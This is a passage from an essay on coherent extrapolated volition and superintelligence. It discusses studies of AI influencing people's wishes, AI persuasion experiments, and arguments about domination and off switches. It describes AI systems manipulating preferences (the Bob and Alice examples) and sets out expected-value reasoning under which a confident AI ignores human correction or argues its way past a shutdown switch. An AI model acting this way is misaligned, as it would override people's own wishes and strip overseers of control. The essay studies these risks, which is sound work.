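A system that asks people what they want, or observes how they react to what it does, also influences their answers. Carroll and colleagues study the consequences in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Their model has a different reward function for each state of mind a person might be in, and the system's actions can move the person between these states, whereas most models of an AI system's choices have a single fixed reward function.

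In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100. One exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at 100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his original state of mind. The table compares ten steps of constant exposure with ten steps of leaving him alone, which counts as 0.

| Whose ratings count | Score for constant exposure | What the system does |
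|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 800 | Makes him a conspiracy theorist |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | Makes him a conspiracy theorist |
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | Leaves him alone |
| All those Bob might have | −1,000 or 1,000 | Leaves him alone, because the ratings disagree |

The third rule seems best here, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the system will keep him that way. The fourth rule lets the system influence him only if every version of Bob would consider the result at least as good as leaving him alone. This is safe, but it may prevent the system from doing anything.

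Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, all of which either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Making the system look only a step or two ahead would protect Bob in the first row, but it could encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait that people enjoy now and resent later.

The numbers also can't show whether an influence is good. If Bob were a patient who dreaded a treatment and was later glad to have had it, the table could stay the same, but many people would want the system to persuade him. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story can make the same mathematical structure seem desirable.

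They put CEV among the rules that treat one version of a person's wishes as the correct one. They object that someone has to make a moral choice about which version is correct, and that even serving the chosen version can lead the person to reject it. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he now rates every moment at −10.

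Yudkowsky would expect CEV to foresee this, since he wanted its rules to change in advance if people would predictably "scream later". But Derek might still think the poems worth the misery, at least until he became a poet. CEV would have to choose between his views before and after becoming one, and more knowledge would not necessarily reconcile them.

### How persuasive AI already is

AI systems can already change people's opinions more effectively than skilled humans can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment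 typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of humans moved people's ratings, compared with a neutral chat about something else, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Movement in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
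| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. AI's lead over them, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, although their own improvement was too small to rule out chance.

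The AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages about as short and as slow as theirs. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. These limits cut the checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, more claims went with more persuasion, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People could barely tell when the other party was making things up.

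AI could also change what people did. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by less than 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. The participants were also paid volunteers, and the researchers had told the AI what to argue for. The experiments therefore don't show that AI systems try to reshape people's wishes on their own, or that one conversation changes what someone deeply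 wants. But a superintelligence that people consulted every day would have many chances to influence them.

### Why contentment is weak evidence

If a system can change people's wishes, their having what they want is weak evidence that their volition prevailed. If nobody could alter wishes, people might be satisfied 90 per cent of the time when the system served their volition and 10 per cent of the time when it didn't. Finding them satisfied would then multiply the odds that the system serves them by nine. But if a system with another goal can make people content 95 per cent of the time by changing their wishes, finding them satisfied is slight evidence that the system doesn't serve them.

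It is better evidence if people keep their wishes after learning how they came to have them. If Bob gave up his conspiracy theories after finding out how the system chose what to show him, they were probably not part of his volition. This test works less well when the influence involves no false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that it can satisfy her more easily by soothing her worries about her health, and she ends up content with her old diet. She might still be content if she knew everything that had happened, although her earlier self would have been horrified. To judge whether the assistant had served Alice, an outsider would have to know what she wanted before it influenced her and decide how much that should still count.

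### The pets of kind owners

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people would lose their freedom even to a system that served their volition perfectly and never manipulated anyone. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), he applies Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it has the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to consider the other's interests as the other sees them.

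On this view, a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. A dog with a kind owner may run wherever it likes, but only because the owner allows it. Laws can be compatible with freedom because citizens can challenge them and, as a last resort, overthrow the government. Sparrow thinks people could not challenge or overthrow a superintelligence. Even if it only carried out decisions that people had made together, they would depend on its willingness to keep doing so.

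He also considers a system guaranteed never to want to harm people. He concludes that people would probably still be unfree, because the system could harm them *if* it wanted to. They would be free only if the system *couldn't* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. He doubts anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. If someone did, any mistake in its fixed idea of people's interests would be permanent.

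Yudkowsky could reply that if extrapolated humanity objected to having a master, CEV would replace itself or shut down. That would answer the objection if the extrapolation were accurate, but the system would be judging a complaint against itself. Sparrow's theory requires the people affected to be able to make the complaint themselves and have it take effect.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2025) argues that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. In *Super-AI*, a Charles Sturt University article about his work, he says that if such domination were bad, it would not be because people had less freedom, as long as the right kind of agent had reduced it. Such an agent would give people as much freedom as it could while still being able to interfere for good reasons. He may be right, and someone facing extinction or tyranny might reasonably accept this kind of domination.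 But people would have to be able to tell whether they had the right kind of agent, and a system of another kind would have good reason to imitate it.

### Better rules without a meddling god

Even without harming anyone, a superintelligence could help people so much that their choices no longer mattered. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is for someone to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 on her own, so it gives her $250.

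This seems like very little interference. But if she had not been going to work, the AI would have predicted that too and given her the full $1,000,000. A different AI might give her $1,000,000 whatever she was going to do.

| | She works | She does no work | Difference her work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that tops her up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| AI that gives a fixed $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

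Yudkowsky's first AI overrides her choices, perhaps without her ever noticing, even though she gets as much money as it wants her to have. The second AI gives her far more but leaves her more control, because every dollar she earns makes her richer.

Yudkowsky's solution is for the superintelligence to improve the conditions people live under and leave the rest to them. He compares this to courts that follow precedent, mainly to make the law predictable so that people can plan, even if a judge could sometimes reach a better result by ignoring an earlier ruling. Similarly, people get an aeroplane to fly by learning how gravity works, not by praying to it for an exception. In his CEV essay, he gives ageing as an example of a background rule he would like to change, and says any new rules should be few enough for people to learn. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he imagines the superintelligence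 fading into the background once it has set up the better rules, and vanishing when it is no longer needed.

This is a good answer to the fear that a superintelligence would run everyone's lives, but it doesn't fully answer Sparrow. The system could change the rules while it exists, and if it vanishes, nobody is left to enforce them or prevent the unchecked competition that Bostrom thought only a singleton could stop.

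Readers of *Free to Optimize* raised two further difficulties. One thought the AI would still determine what people did unless the world was simple enough for people to be better optimisers than the AI. If the AI could predict everyone's choices under each possible set of rules, it might pick the rules that led to the choices it wanted. The other doubted that improved rules could be as simple as gravity. Applying a rule that prevents murder but permits surgery, for example, takes enough intelligence to distinguish a murderer from a surgeon, so people might still end up living under the judgement of an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that people find judges' decisions fairly predictable because they can follow similar reasoning, but conceded that meddling gods would be less predictable because they would be cleverer than people.

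### Systems that accept correction

A superintelligence would be less like a master if people could stop it. Yudkowsky wanted a young CEV system to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down when people's volitions had too much spread or muddle to give a clear answer. Before the final launch, the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge" to examine the predicted future and approve or reject it.

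The programmers could refuse to go ahead, but they could not adjust the result to suit themselves. Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If they refused, they could try again with a different design, but he thought they should make no more than about three attempts. Choosing among three futures gives them 1.6 bits of influence, while choosing among sixteen would give them 4.

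The judge's task would be very hard. Yudkowsky asks how an American from 1800 would react to the America of 2000. He writes that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that some might have wondered whether ending slavery was worth it if this was the result. A judge could prevent moral progress by rejecting every future that horrified him, or approve a disaster by ignoring his horror.

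Yudkowsky thought there must eventually be a last decision, after which the programmers would have no special role. From then on, only extrapolated humanity could stop the system. If living people demanded that it stop and their extrapolated selves disagreed, it might carry on. He expected the two to come to agree as people learnt more, until direct votes could replace the extrapolation. Before then, people would depend on the system's account of what they would eventually think.

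The alternative is to leave an off switch with living people. A system that is unsure what they want can have its own reason not to interfere with the switch. Suppose it estimates that a plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −30. Going ahead is worth an average of 8 − 6 = 2. If people can recognise a bad plan and stop it, letting them decide is worth an average of 8.

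The system has less reason to let people decide as it becomes more confident. If it is 99.9 per cent sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.96 and letting people decide is worth 9.99, and a gain of 0.03 might not justify even a short delay. If people also stop one good plan in ten by mistake, letting them decide is worth only 8.99, and the system does better by its own estimate if it ignores them. A superintelligence that understood people's volition better than they did would therefore have the least reason to let them correct it.

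Designers could try to make a superintelligence accept correction however confident it was. Yudkowsky recalls realising early on that a system that maximises a fixed utility function won't let anyone tamper with that function. He would therefore need a utility function that people could correct, and that stayed correctable when the system rewrote itself. His essay doesn't explain how to design one. Arbital advises leaving coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for a later system and starting with one that carries out limited tasks, because an AI with an open-ended mission is harder to make safe.

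An off switch also protects people only if they would use it when they should. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. A system that could argue against being switched off might never have to disable the switch. The experiment with short, slow messages suggests limiting how much a system can say, and how fast, when people are deciding whether to stop it. But nobody has tested this precaution on a system much more persuasive than those of 2026.

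Someone also has to hold the switch. If a single company or government holds it, everyone else depends on its goodwill, which is the kind of power Sparrow objects to. If everyone has a veto, one person can stop a system that billions rely on. A vote avoids both problems, but then the 80 per cent in Yudkowsky's example could keep the system running against the wishes of the other 20 per cent.
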